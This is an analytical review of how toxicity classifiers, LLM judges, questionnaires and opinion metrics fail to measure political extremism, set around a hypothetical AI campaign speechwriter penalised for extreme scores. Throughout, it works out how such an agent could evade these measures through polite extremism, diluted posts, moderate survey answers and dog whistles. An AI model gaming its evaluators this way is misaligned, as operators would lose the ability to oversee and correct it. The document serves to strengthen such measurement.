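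The five services also flagged too much harmless speech. They often treated identity terms such as "black" as signs of hate, and they overflagged reclaimed slurs and counterspeech, which challenges hate speech and often borrows its vocabulary. Training data is a likely cause, because people who attack a group usually name it, and a model can learn to associate the name with the attack. Jigsaw found in an early evaluation that its Perspective API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It published the failure and later modified the tool, but Hede and colleagues still found raised scores for many identity words. Perspective API also flags African-American English disproportionately, and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders can measure these disparities but can't explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who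 the annotators were.

False alarms also give a campaign writer penalised for high toxicity scores an incentive to remove content that isn't toxic. A speech that defends the right of Muslims to hold office might score higher than a courteous speech that proposes to take that right away. The writer of the first speech could lower its score by dropping the defence, and an operator who watched only the score would count this as moderation.

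All of these errors matter more in ordinary use, where hate speech is rare. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, in twelve samples covering eight languages and four countries. They ranked each sample by classifier score and calculated average precision, which summarises how precise the flags remain as the threshold is lowered to catch more of the hate. Perspective API's average precision in English was 95.1% on HateCheck, a set of purpose-written test cases, but 10.1% on the random tweets. A random ordering would have achieved about 0.4%, the share of those tweets that were hateful, so the score did help identify hate speech. But among the highest-scoring tweets, more were merely offensive than hateful.

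In ten of the twelve samples, political hate was over-represented among the tweets that the best available classifier missed. This agrees with the result for memes, although Tonneau and colleagues used different material and explicitly counted political groups as possible targets. They attribute part of the problem to academic datasets that contain too little political hate. Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in the datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance, so adding more examples of the usual kind is unlikely to fix the problem.

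### Silent retraining

A text's toxicity score can also fall without any change to the text. Pozzobon and colleagues showed this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split into an opening and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the openings and measure how toxic the continuations it writes are. The collection's original Perspective API scores date from September 2020 or earlier. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023.

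The paper reports that the number of toxic openings fell by 49% after rescoring, but the counts in its own table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. The text was the same both times, so the classifier must have changed. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The dataset's creators had chosen the sentences so that 25,000 fell into each quarter of the scale, but after the rescoring only 5,228 remained in the top quarter.

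Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored old outputs from the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds models over time and had kept each model's original scores. On the main measure, the share of outputs rated toxic, 24 models changed rank. Only 13 had a different value, some by tiny amounts; the others changed rank because a neighbouring model did. OpenAI's text-curie-001 changed most, moving from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models kept roughly the same ranks. HELM had been running for only about six months. The researchers found no announcement that explained the size of the changes in another recent set of results.

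If a campaign writer's score falls between January and June, the operator therefore has to consider whether the scoring tool changed, as well as whether the writer became more moderate or is evading the score. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of control texts and rescoring it every time. If the control texts' scores fall too, the tool has changed. From 2027 nobody will be able to run this check on Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which remain a fixed reference for those texts but can't be used to score new ones.

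### One tool as filter and grader

The errors compound when developers use the same classifier to filter a language model's training data and grade its outputs. Any polite extremism that passed the filter is still in the training data. If the model learns to reproduce it, the classifier misses it again and gives the outputs a good grade. Developers also can't tell from the grade whether the filter wrongly removed harmless speech from the training data.

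Based on the meme figures, the imaginary classifier that detects only tone would remove 44 of every 100 memes. Six of the remaining 56 would be intolerant, so filtering would lower the intolerant share from 37% to 11%. But if the developer also used the classifier as the grader, it would flag none of the 56, and the developer would conclude that the share was zero.

Hartmann and colleagues found this loop in some of the field's most influential resources. Researchers labeled RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective API, used such labels to train methods for reducing toxicity, and then evaluated those methods with Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that an instrument must be independent of the system it evaluates. Bianchi and colleagues also relied on the tool, though their study was designed to separate tone from content. Because intolerant tweets are scarce, they used Perspective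 API to find potentially toxic ones for about 60% of their annotated sample. Their annotators judged each tweet independently, but were less likely to see civil intolerance that Perspective API scores low.

### The case for toxicity scores

At its peak, Perspective API processed 500 million requests a day for free and responded in about a tenth of a second. No team of human readers could do this, and Pozzobon and colleagues note that people who read highly toxic material for a living risk lasting psychological harm. Tonneau and colleagues found that Perspective API also outperformed the open-source classifiers in every language they compared except German, though an open-source classifier trained for Nigeria beat it there. They credit Jigsaw with optimising for real-world use, while academic developers optimised for datasets.

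A weak classifier can still help moderators choose which tweets to read. If they reviewed only the 1% of tweets that the best classifier ranked highest, they would find 20–40% of the hate speech in most of the samples, compared with about 1% if they read a random 1% of tweets. But to find more than 80%, they would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets, which for English came to 5.1 million in one day.

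Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw's failures are unusually visible because it published documentation, data and evaluations of its own bias, and that closed competitors may be no better.

Researchers who still use the tool often limit their claims. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), which compares conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, cites the tool's documentation and the ease of comparison with earlier studies as reasons for using it, and uses the scores only to measure relative levels of toxicity. This is reasonable if the classifier makes similar errors on both platforms. That assumption is much less safe in a comparison of a campaign writer before and after a penalty, because the penalty may change the share of extreme speeches that are polite, and therefore the classifier's error rate.

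### Language models as judges

Jigsaw gives advances in AI as one reason for closing Perspective API, and many researchers now use a language model to rate posts instead. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, used one to measure severity because Perspective API returns only a likelihood. The model rated the severity of each post from 1 to 5. The study compared ratings from several models with human ratings and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano performed best, but used Gemma3-4B, a small open model, because OpenAI's service cost nearly ten times as much. An operator with millions of posts to rate may also choose a model based on cost.

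Even a capable language model can't identify polite extremism in comments that a toxicity filter has already removed. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* used a language model to identify whom each comment attacked, choosing among 18 categories. On 626 comments, its answers agreed with human coding at a Jaccard index of 0.724, the number of targets both named divided by the number that either named. But the model received only comments in the top tenth of Perspective API scores, so a civil comment proposing to strip an opponent of his rights would probably have been removed before the model could classify it.

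Direct comparisons give mixed results. Tonneau and colleagues found that two language models with 8 billion parameters, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, did worse than purpose-trained classifiers when prompted to detect hate speech. These were small models from 2024, chosen to save computing costs, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges available now. Herrmann and colleagues tested a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on their memes without training it for the task. It missed 16% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 21% of the tolerant ones.

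The imaginary classifier that detects only tone has the same error rates, to the nearest percentage point. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that GPT-5.1 ignored content. The model was less accurate at recognising incivility (74%) than intolerance (81%), which suggests that it was responding to more than tone. But a judge that responds to content and one that reacts to rudeness can have the same overall error rates, so these rates can't show which kind GPT-5.1 is. Its error rate on the civil but intolerant memes alone would be far more informative.

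An operator can tell a prompted judge what to score, an advantage that better training data wouldn't give a fixed classifier. Hartmann and colleagues describe open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take a written policy as part of their input. An operator could write a policy about the position a speech promotes and tell the model to ignore how politely it is expressed. The model might not manage this, and its scores would depend partly on the wording of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues warn that users version their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw versioned its models. OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of thirteen categories, and the company can change the underlying model without changing its name, so the service could repeat the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found.

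Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that better text classifiers will not be enough, because toxicity isn't in the text. They define it as a property of an event, written

e = (x, C, a),

where x is the message, C the context and a the audience. The event is toxic if the audience perceives a violation of relevant norms and this perception causes it stress. By this definition, an insult in Chinese to somebody who knows no Chinese has low toxicity, while a joke meant kindly can be toxic. The definition accounts for reclaimed slurs and coded abuse, which have different effects on different audiences.

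Using this framework would not turn toxicity into a measure of extremity, however. When a candidate courteously proposes to bar a minority from office, supporters may perceive no violation and feel no stress, so the event isn't toxic for them, though it could be highly toxic for members of the minority. An operator would have to decide whose reaction counts, and a radical programme would get a low score if the operator asked only the voters the speech was written to please.

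Almost all of this evidence comes from texts that weren't written with the score in mind, so it shows that extreme views can be framed politely but not that agents under pressure will do so. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) comes nearest to testing this. It measured civility with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. A calmer tone can evidently accompany a more polarised position, but this pairing alone doesn't show that a penalty caused it. The 6% of memes that were civil and intolerant come from a curated benchmark, so they don't show what a penalty would do either. The share could be much higher among speeches by a writer that loses reward for every insult, or no higher if its audience wants the insults.

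## Comparisons of ideological scores and the blind spot of each

A campaign office whose toxicity score misses politely worded extremism can try to score ideology directly. It could give its speechwriting agent a political questionnaire, place the agent's speeches on a left-right scale, or summarise the opinions of a simulated electorate. Each method reduces a political position to one or two numbers, so an agent penalised for extreme scores can lower them while remaining extreme in ways the method doesn't record.

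### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements about political, economic and cultural questions. Respondents choose how strongly they agree or disagree with each one, and their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In a simplified version that weights every statement equally, the position on one axis is

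x = (1/n) Σ dⱼaⱼ,

where n is the number of statements on that axis and aⱼ is the answer to statement j, from −1 for strong disagreement to +1 for strong agreement. The factor dⱼ is +1 if agreeing moves the respondent towards one end of the axis and −1 if it moves them towards the other. An operator could use |x|, the distance from the centre, as an extremity score.

A radical agent can lower its extremity score, |x|, without becoming more moderate. If mild agreement counts half as much as strong agreement, choosing "agree" instead of "strongly agree" throughout halves the score. Radical left-wing answers to some statements can also cancel radical right-wing answers to others. If the test has as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones, an agent that gives the same answer to all of them scores exactly in the centre. The base version of OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered this way in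 *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025), saying no in all 1,222 trials.

A model's score also depends on the persona it is given. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the test to seven open models under 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. Even without political instructions, the personas spread the smallest models' answers over 14–35% of the compass and the largest models' answers over as much as 49%. Adding a right-authoritarian cue moved every model in the intended direction, but a left-libertarian cue moved three of the four smallest models right instead of left on the economic axis. An AI agent that writes for a campaign could therefore score near the centre when tested without a persona and far from it when writing as a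 particular candidate.

Small changes in wording matter too. Haller and colleagues took seven statements about values from a questionnaire that the Swiss voting-advice site Smartvote gives to parliamentary candidates, and wrote 50 paraphrases of each. Their bias score for a statement is

bias = p̂ − p,

where p̂ is the average probability that the model gives to "yes" and p is the share of elected politicians who said yes. When they simply asked the models, the score's standard deviation across paraphrases ranged from 23 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 37 for OLMo. In one case, the model's answer flipped from no to yes between two versions of the claim that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. An operator who tried several phrasings and kept the one with the lowest score could report a large improvement in a model that hadn't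 changed.

To make the score vary less, Haller and colleagues first showed the model one politician's answers to 60 other questions, then had it predict that politician's answer to the target question. They repeated this for up to 192 politicians and averaged the predictions. The standard deviation fell from 30 points to 11.5 for the largest Llama model, but only from 25 to 22 for GPT-3.5. For the smallest Llama model, random answers reduced the variation about as much as real ones, so the benefit probably came in large part from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

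This method misses errors that cancel out. Suppose half the politicians agree with a statement, and the model gives each of them a 51% chance of holding the opposite of their real view. Every prediction is wrong, but the bias is zero. The method also measures only how a model predicts other people's politics, which may differ from the politics it promotes in a speech.

Restricting the answers to fixed choices can also change the result. Röttger and colleagues (2024), as discussed by Haller and colleagues, argued that real users rarely ask a chatbot survey questions, and found that a model's responses and biases can differ strongly when it answers open-ended questions in its own words. Bernardelle and colleagues report a similar result from Wright and colleagues (2024), who gave several models the Political Compass Test. In defence of fixed choices, Bernardelle and colleagues cite Rozado (2024),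 who found that the direction of models' biases stayed consistent, but direction alone doesn't show how extreme a model is.

Fixed-choice questions are popular because they take little compute. Bernardelle and colleagues needed about 260 million answers to cover seven models, 200,000 personas, three versions of each persona and 62 statements, and they judged open answers impractical at that scale. But if an operator penalised the campaign writer for extreme questionnaire answers, the writer could learn 62 moderate answers and go on writing the same speeches.

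### Placement of free text

Scoring the speeches themselves avoids this problem. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, did this for Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is a language-model agent. From 7 million posts by 32,000 agents, they selected 168,591 that contained at least one of 253 political terms. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, instructed to read as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, labelled each post by majority vote, and two people settled the cases without a majority. An agent's leaning is

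ψ = (L − C) / (L + C + M),

where L, C and M are the numbers of its liberal, conservative and moderate posts.

An agent with ten liberal posts and no others scores 1. If it keeps those posts and adds 30 moderate ones, it scores 0.25, although its followers can still read the same ten liberal posts. With one more moderate post, it drops out of Hashemi and Macy's analysis of political networks, which leaves out agents with scores closer to zero than 0.25. They did not test this kind of dilution, but it follows from the formula. Adding moderate posts would also dilute the average in Le Mens and Gallego's method, even though that method scores how radical each sentence is.

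An operator could guard against dilution by tracking an agent's most extreme posts as well as its average. If the score were the 90th percentile of the posts' extremity, the agent would need more than 90 moderate posts to hide its ten liberal ones. This score would still miss posts that contain none of the 253 terms, because the labelling model never receives them.

### Opinions of a population

For a simulated electorate of N agents with opinions oᵢ between −1 and 1 and a mean opinion ō, the three usual summaries are

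variance = (1/N) Σ (oᵢ − ō)²

mean absolute opinion = (1/N) Σ |oᵢ|

share beyond a cut-off = (number of agents with |oᵢ| ≥ c) / N.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues use the variance and the mean absolute opinion. *SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation framework for policy debates, adds the share of agents with opinions beyond a cut-off of 0.6. The table applies all three measures to invented populations of four agents.

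| Opinions | Variance | Mean absolute opinion | Share at or beyond 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Two at −0.5, two at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0% |
| All at 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0% |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| One at 1, three at 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 25% |
| All at 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |

A penalty on variance is lower for four agents who all score 0.9 than for two moderate pairs who disagree, because unanimity brings the variance to zero. The easiest way to minimize the penalty may be to win over the other side completely.

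The mean absolute opinion ranks these two groups correctly, but it can't distinguish one zealot among three neutral agents from four agents with a slight lean. The cut-off detects the zealot, but it gives the same count for four agents at 0.59 as for four at 0. If four agents at 0.61 all moved to 0.59, the score would fall from 100% to zero. An agent penalised on this score gains nothing from moderating further once it is below the cut-off.

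The average opinion, calculated without absolute values, is the easiest score to misread. Yang and colleagues simulated a debate about the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. The agents' average opinion was −0.001, almost neutral, but their average absolute opinion was 0.49.

Yang and colleagues also measure diversity by sorting opinions into five bins and calculating the entropy,

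H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of agents in each bin. It runs from 0, when all agents are in one bin, to about 2.3, when they are spread evenly. In a run with 43 agents debating Australia's social-media ban, it fell from about 2.3 to 1.3, while variance stayed low. An operator might welcome this as a calmer electorate. Yang and colleagues count the loss of diversity as a bad sign, because agents became nearly identical to others in the same social role. Entropy can't settle the matter because it ignores where the bins are. It is 1 when half the agents are at each extreme, and it is also 1 when they are split between two neighbouring bins near the centre.

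### Fixed agents in the average

Some simulations contain agents whose opinions never change, and the score depends on whether it includes them. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed extreme views in a population of 104 and let them interact during a simulated congressional election. Every agent rated six attitudes from 1 to 7, and Chen and colleagues counted a rating as polarised if it was at most 2 or at least 6. They ran the simulation with four language models.

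| Model | Polarised share, all agents | Polarised share, without the five extremists | Distance between extremists and others | Spread among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | 0.761 | 1.377 | 1.183 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.779 | 0.768 | 1.260 | 1.344 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.787 | 0.776 | 1.295 | 1.496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.418 | 0.389 | 3.355 | 1.338 |

Leaving out the extremists lowers the polarised share by at most 0.03. The drop is small mostly because the five extremists make up less than 5% of the population, so removing them can't change the share by more than 0.05.

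The measures themselves disagree much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has by far the lowest polarised share but the largest distance between the extremists and everyone else, both because its ordinary agents mostly ended up far from the extremists. With the other models, the ordinary agents moved towards the extremists, which reduced the distance. A penalty on that distance would therefore favour the populations that radicalised. The spread among ordinary agents is also misleading. It is smallest for GPT-5.5, although 76% of that model's ordinary agents' ratings are near one end of the scale. Variance has the same weakness here as in the four-agent example, which was constructed to show it.

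The result also depends on when the shift is measured. After one round, Claude's agents had moved 2.5 points towards the extremists' ratings, compared with about 2.9 for the other models. Claude's agents then drifted back, reducing their shift to 0.9 points by round five. An operator who stopped after the first round would have found little difference between the models.

Including the fixed agents in an average can reverse a trend. In a simulated financial crisis, Chen and colleagues raised the number of extremists from one to ten. The average shift towards the extremists' ratings rose from 2.796 to 2.825 across all agents, but fell from 2.790 to 2.761 among ordinary agents. Both changes are too small to mean much without error estimates, but they illustrate how an average over all agents can rise just because more of them are fixed at the extreme.

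The same arithmetic can make a population look more moderate. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues test several defences, including moderators, users who always hold a neutral opinion, and their formula for mean absolute opinion averages over all users. If a tenth of the users, whose opinions had been typical, became moderators and influenced nobody, the score would still fall by about a tenth. To find out whether the moderators had persuaded anyone, an operator would have to leave them out of the average.

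A rating near the end of a scale isn't always an extreme political position. Two of Chen and colleagues' six attitudes are the intention to vote and support for reforms such as limits on campaign finance. An agent who is certain to vote therefore counts as polarised on that item, and the population would score as more moderate if its agents became unsure whether to vote.

### Stated attitudes and simulated behaviour

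An agent's answers can become more moderate while its behaviour stays the same. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built agents from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large voter survey. Each agent's private instructions described its demographics, ideology and interests, and stated whom it loved and hated, which party it belonged to, and how it had voted. The researchers removed these last three kinds of partisan statement one at a time.

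Each agent first answered a questionnaire. It rated its own party and the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and the gap is

Δ = T(own party) − T(other party).

It also said whether members of each party were honest, selfish and so on, and whether it would follow them online. Then 500 agents spent 5,000 steps on a simulated version of Twitter, reposting messages and choosing whom to follow. Michailidis and colleagues measured the resulting network with the E-I index,

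(E − I) / (E + I),

where E is the number of links between the parties and I the number within them. A network with no links between the parties scores −1, and one with equal numbers of both kinds of link scores 0. They repeated each condition ten times, and report that the results hold across four language models.

When all the partisan statements were included, the thermometer gap was 15 points larger among the agents than among the survey's human respondents. Removing the statements about love and hate reduced the gap to the human level, but had almost no effect on the traits that agents attributed to the other party, whether they said they would follow its members, or the links they formed. An operator who relied on the thermometer would have concluded that the agents were no more partisan than real voters, although hardly any of them followed anyone from the other party.

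Links between the parties became much more common once the researchers also removed party membership. Among American state legislators on Twitter, 21.5% of links cross party lines, which corresponds to an E-I index of −0.57. Republican agents came close to that rate at this stage, but Democratic agents did so only after the researchers removed their past votes too, and by then the thermometer gap had fallen below the human level. No version of the agents matched every human benchmark. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are rough, because legislators and people who follow politicians are not typical users.

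They also removed the partisan statements from the agents' public biographies but left their private instructions unchanged. The network hardly changed. A classifier that read only the biographies would presumably have rated these agents as less partisan, even though they kept following their own side. This is close to changing the wording without changing the stance, though a biography is much shorter than a campaign speech and does less to persuade people.

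Behavioural measures can also disagree with each other. Hashemi and Macy calculated several of them for the 1,988 Chirper.ai agents with a clear political leaning. One polarisation measure was 0.78, compared with 0.33–0.42 in human networks, so the agents appeared more polarised than people. But their assortativity, which measures how strongly users link to others like themselves, was 0.13, well below the 0.58 found among people.

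Behaviour is also easy to fake if it takes little effort. An agent can improve its E-I index by following opponents to insult them. Hashemi and Macy's remedy for toxic posts has only been tested on stated intentions. They asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their old toxic posts again, and prompted half of them to consider the harm first. The prompted agents were 43% less willing to share it, but Hashemi and Macy caution that willingness is not the same as posting.

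### Exploitation and combined scores

None of these experiments trained an agent to lower an ideological score, so they show only that exploitation is possible. The thermometer result comes closest to showing that it happens, because one score fell while the behaviour stayed the same, but the researchers caused the drop by editing the agents' instructions. The paraphrase experiment shows that a score can change even though the model is the same, and the simulations with extremists show that two scores can rank the same populations in opposite orders. Haller and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 not to adopt extreme views from its context, which might explain why it predicted politicians' answers poorly, but they had no way to check this.

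An obvious response is to combine several scores, and sometimes this closes a gap completely. Adding the square of the mean opinion to the variance gives

variance + ō² = (1/N) Σ oᵢ²,

the average squared distance from the centre. Four agents at 0.9 now score 0.81 and the two moderate pairs score 0.25, which is the right order. The combination works because the added term measures exactly what the variance leaves out.

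A less careful combination can be worse than one good score. Suppose the operator adds the variance to the mean absolute opinion. The two moderate pairs score 0.75, and a unanimous group scores the absolute value of its shared opinion, so four agents at 0.7 rank as less extreme than the two pairs. The mean absolute opinion alone would have ranked them correctly. Adding the share of agents beyond 0.6 corrects the ranking for the group at 0.7, but a group at 0.59 still ranks as less extreme than the pairs. The operator could instead set a separate limit for each score, so that a low variance can't offset a high mean absolute opinion.

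However, all of these formulas use the same recorded opinions. If an agent reports an opinion of 0.1 but writes speeches that promote 0.9, they are all wrong, and combining them can't reveal the error. Scores are harder to satisfy together when they use different inputs. In Michailidis and colleagues' experiment, removing the statements about love and hate improved only the thermometer score, so an operator who also looked at the network would have noticed the discrepancy. The operator could also add paired prompts, which differ in a single detail, such as a name, to test for covert bias.

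Adding inputs makes evasion harder, but it doesn't guarantee moderation. If all the scores enter the penalty, the campaign writer can learn to give mild questionnaire answers, dilute its posts and add a few token links to opponents, and each of these may lose it fewer votes than changing its programme would. A longer list of scores also gives the operator more chances to find one that has improved. On Chirper.ai, the agents are more divided than people by one standard network measure and less divided by another, so an operator needs to choose the measure before seeing the results.

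## Dog whistles among human speakers and the attempts to detect them

Words can mean different things to different people, and political speakers often exploit this. A dog whistle has an innocent meaning for most hearers and a second, political meaning for a particular group. Every score computed from a speech or post ignores this difference and treats the words as having the same meaning for everyone. People used dog whistles long before AI agents competed for votes, so there is a record of when speakers use coded language and how well anyone can detect it.

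### Two audiences, two meanings

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2019 speech, in which an American senator attacked a "cosmopolitan elite", to explain how dog whistles work. Many listeners would take the phrase to mean worldly, well-travelled people, but others recognised it as an attack on Jews. In a scheme from the linguists Henderson and McCready, the speaker conveys both the content of the sentence and a persona, meaning the kind of person the speaker is. Outsiders pick up only the content, while members of the in-group also recognise the persona and use both to work out the coded meaning. Because the literal meaning is an ordinary thing to say, the speaker has plausible deniability and can answer a charge of antisemitism by saying that he never mentioned Jews.

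Some dog whistles signal only the speaker's persona. A religious phrase, for example, can show evangelical Christians that a politician is one of them without changing what the sentence means. Others add to the message by referring to a group indirectly or implying a second purpose for a policy. This second kind matters most for an extremity score because the intended audience hears a more extreme stance than the text literally states.

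Somebody who doesn't know a slang word usually notices the gap and can ask about it, whereas a dog whistle gives outsiders a complete meaning and no reason to look for another. Altered spellings stop software filters from matching a word that human readers can still recognise. These categories overlap in practice. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts coded hate speech in Chinese into ten candidate types that include both abbreviation and irony, and Mendelsohn and colleagues count arbitrary substitutes for group names as dog whistles. But the difference matters to moderators, who can ban an altered spelling with little effect on other posts because it has no other use, while banning a dog whistle also removes every innocent use of the phrase.

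A dog whistle can pay off even if no classifier is involved. Suppose that 40% of an audience are committed supporters and 60% are other voters, and that three versions of a speech do as follows (the figures are invented):

| Speech | Supporters won | Other voters won | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly extreme | 90% | 30% | 54% |
| Coded | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Moderate | 50% | 55% | 53% |

The coded speech does better than the open one with this mixed audience, but worse with supporters alone. The other voters' disapproval of the open speech has the same effect as a penalty. If those voters learn the code and react as they would to the open speech, the coded version falls to 50% and the speaker gains nothing by using code.

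### Speakers who adapt to their audience

Blackington and Cayton, in *Populism's dual use of conspiracy theories*, test both predictions on Polish politics. In April 2010 a plane crashed at Smoleńsk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board, most of them Polish officials. They were travelling to commemorate the Katyń massacre of 1940, in which the Soviet secret police murdered more than 21,000 Poles. Investigators blamed fog and pilot error, but conspiracy theorists soon blamed explosions. Officials of the populist party Law and Justice have sometimes hinted at these theories and sometimes endorsed them.

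Blackington and Cayton collected nine speeches that the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, gave at anniversary commemorations of the crash between 2012 and 2022, and 433 tweets that the party's official account posted on the same date from 2010 to 2022. They argue that the marches attract committed supporters, while Twitter reaches a more mixed public. They ran a structural topic model on each collection. This algorithm finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and it produced five topics for the speeches and five for the tweets, which the researchers then labelled themselves.

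| Topics | Share of speeches | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of conspiracy theories | 69.1% | 10.9% |
| Links between the crash and Katyń, counted as a dog whistle | no such topic | 24.2% |
| Memorialisation | 16.8% | 33.0% |

The rest of the speech content appeals to national unity, while the rest of the tweet content gives broadcast details and summarizes Kaczyński's speeches. The gap in conspiracy content is 58 percentage points, or 57 using the 12% given for the tweets in Blackington and Cayton's text.

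This probably overstates the difference. The largest speech topic, at 33.2%, is mostly the names of activists and a newspaper that promote the theories, and mentioning an organiser isn't the same as endorsing his claims. Without that topic, the speeches' share is 35.9%, still about three times the share in the tweets. Blackington and Cayton also read the speeches and found explicit endorsements in seven of the nine, including one from 2022 that called the crash an assassination. The 164 tweets that quoted Kaczyński's speeches directly tended to use less conspiratorial lines, such as vague appeals to the truth. These quotations are better evidence than the topic shares because they allow a comparison between what one man said to supporters and what his party chose to repeat to everyone else.

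Other explanations remain possible. The average speech has 977 words and the average tweet 16, so a speech has more room for an accusation. Nobody measured who read the tweets, so the claim that their audience was mixed rests mainly on general research about Polish social-media users. People who follow a party's official account may be much more loyal to that party than social-media users in general.

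The evidence is weaker for the second prediction, that speakers become explicit once outsiders learn the code. Explicit endorsements on Twitter increased over the years, and by 2022 the account was quoting Kaczyński's question about whether the crash had been an accident or "something entirely different". But Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, which made accusations against Russia easier to believe. Blackington and Cayton also take the widening confidence intervals around their estimates as a sign that hints and endorsements were merging, but a wider interval shows only that an estimate is less certain.

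Mendelsohn and colleagues searched a longer record, US congressional speeches from 1920 to 2020, for racial dog whistles. The phrases became more frequent after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and their use kept rising until the 1990s. This fits the historical account that politicians turned to coded language as open racism became less acceptable. But the search also counted literal uses, so frequent debates about welfare or crime would raise a decade's count whatever the speakers meant.

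One of these phrases was the name of a Black murderer who featured in a Republican advertisement in the 1988 presidential campaign. That year, the members of Congress who mentioned him were very conservative on average. After critics called the advertisement racist, the speakers who used his name were soon more liberal on average, and the name stopped working as a dog whistle. Counting uses of the name would not have distinguished the earlier speakers from the later ones.

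### A book written for two kinds of reader

In *Dog-whistle politics in far-right discourse*, Langer, Hartleb and Schiebel (2026) examine one text in detail, *Remigration*, a 2024 book by the Austrian far-right activist Martin Sellner. They read the whole book and reduced its recurring themes to five tropes: a German "guilt cult" around the Holocaust, replacement migration, cultural infiltration, manipulation by the mainstream media, and identity politics. For each trope, they quote passages and argue that neutral-sounding terms carry exclusionary messages for readers who know far-right ideology.

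Langer and colleagues' discussion of the "guilt cult" shows most clearly how a penalty can select for wording that avoids it. Holocaust denial has legal consequences in Germany and Austria. In the passages they analyse, Sellner's book presents remembrance as a means of making Germans accept immigration, without denying that the Holocaust happened. They argue that this lets him draw on antisemitic resentment while avoiding the consequences of denial.

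Much of the book isn't coded. According to Langer and colleagues, it advocates the forced or incentivised return of immigrants who are not ethnically European, along with their European-born descendants, whether or not they are citizens, a proposal any reader can understand. They also say that the passages on replacement migration go beyond dog-whistling, because they restate a conspiracy theory in the dry language of demography. A model judge that pays attention to content could in principle recognise this polite framing. It is much harder to establish from the text alone that a complaint about the media has a second, antisemitic meaning.

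The case study shows that a coded reading of the book is possible, but not how common such readings are. Langer and colleagues examined one book, chose excerpts to illustrate their argument and report no measure of agreement between coders. In describing their method, they name "ethnopluralism", the idea that ethnic groups should live separately, as one of the selected tropes, but it isn't among the five they analyse. They didn't study readers, and they often say only that a passage "can" serve as a dog whistle. The word "remigration" has spread. Germany's AfD put it in its 2025 election manifesto, and Austria's Freedom Party campaigned in 2024 for an EU commissioner for remigration, but neither fact shows how voters understand the word.

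### Detection by language models

Automatic detection would make such interpretation faster and more consistent. Much of this work depends on a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, that Mendelsohn and colleagues collected from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and wikis. They then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could identify the hidden meanings. Their prompts included a definition of dog whistles, the word "secretly" as a cue, both, or neither.

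| Prompt | Correct hidden meanings |
|---|---|
| No definition, no cue | 8.5% |
| Cue only | 29.6% |
| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Definition and cue | 54.3% |

GPT-3 had evidently learned many meanings that it gave only when the prompt suggested there was a hidden meaning to find. Every prompt also named the expression. An operator who scores a campaign speech doesn't know which phrase to ask about, or whether the speech contains a dog whistle at all.

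Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API. They filled 237 templates for hateful sentences with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle, producing 7,665 sentences. Those with dog whistles scored as less toxic on average. This may be partly because the classifier treats group names themselves as signs of hate, a signal that disappears when the name is replaced. The lower score may also be reasonable from an outsider's perspective, since a sentence that insults bankers is less hateful than one that insults Jews if the reader takes "bankers" literally. The experiment shows that the score depends on the literal wording, which is enough to make evasion possible.

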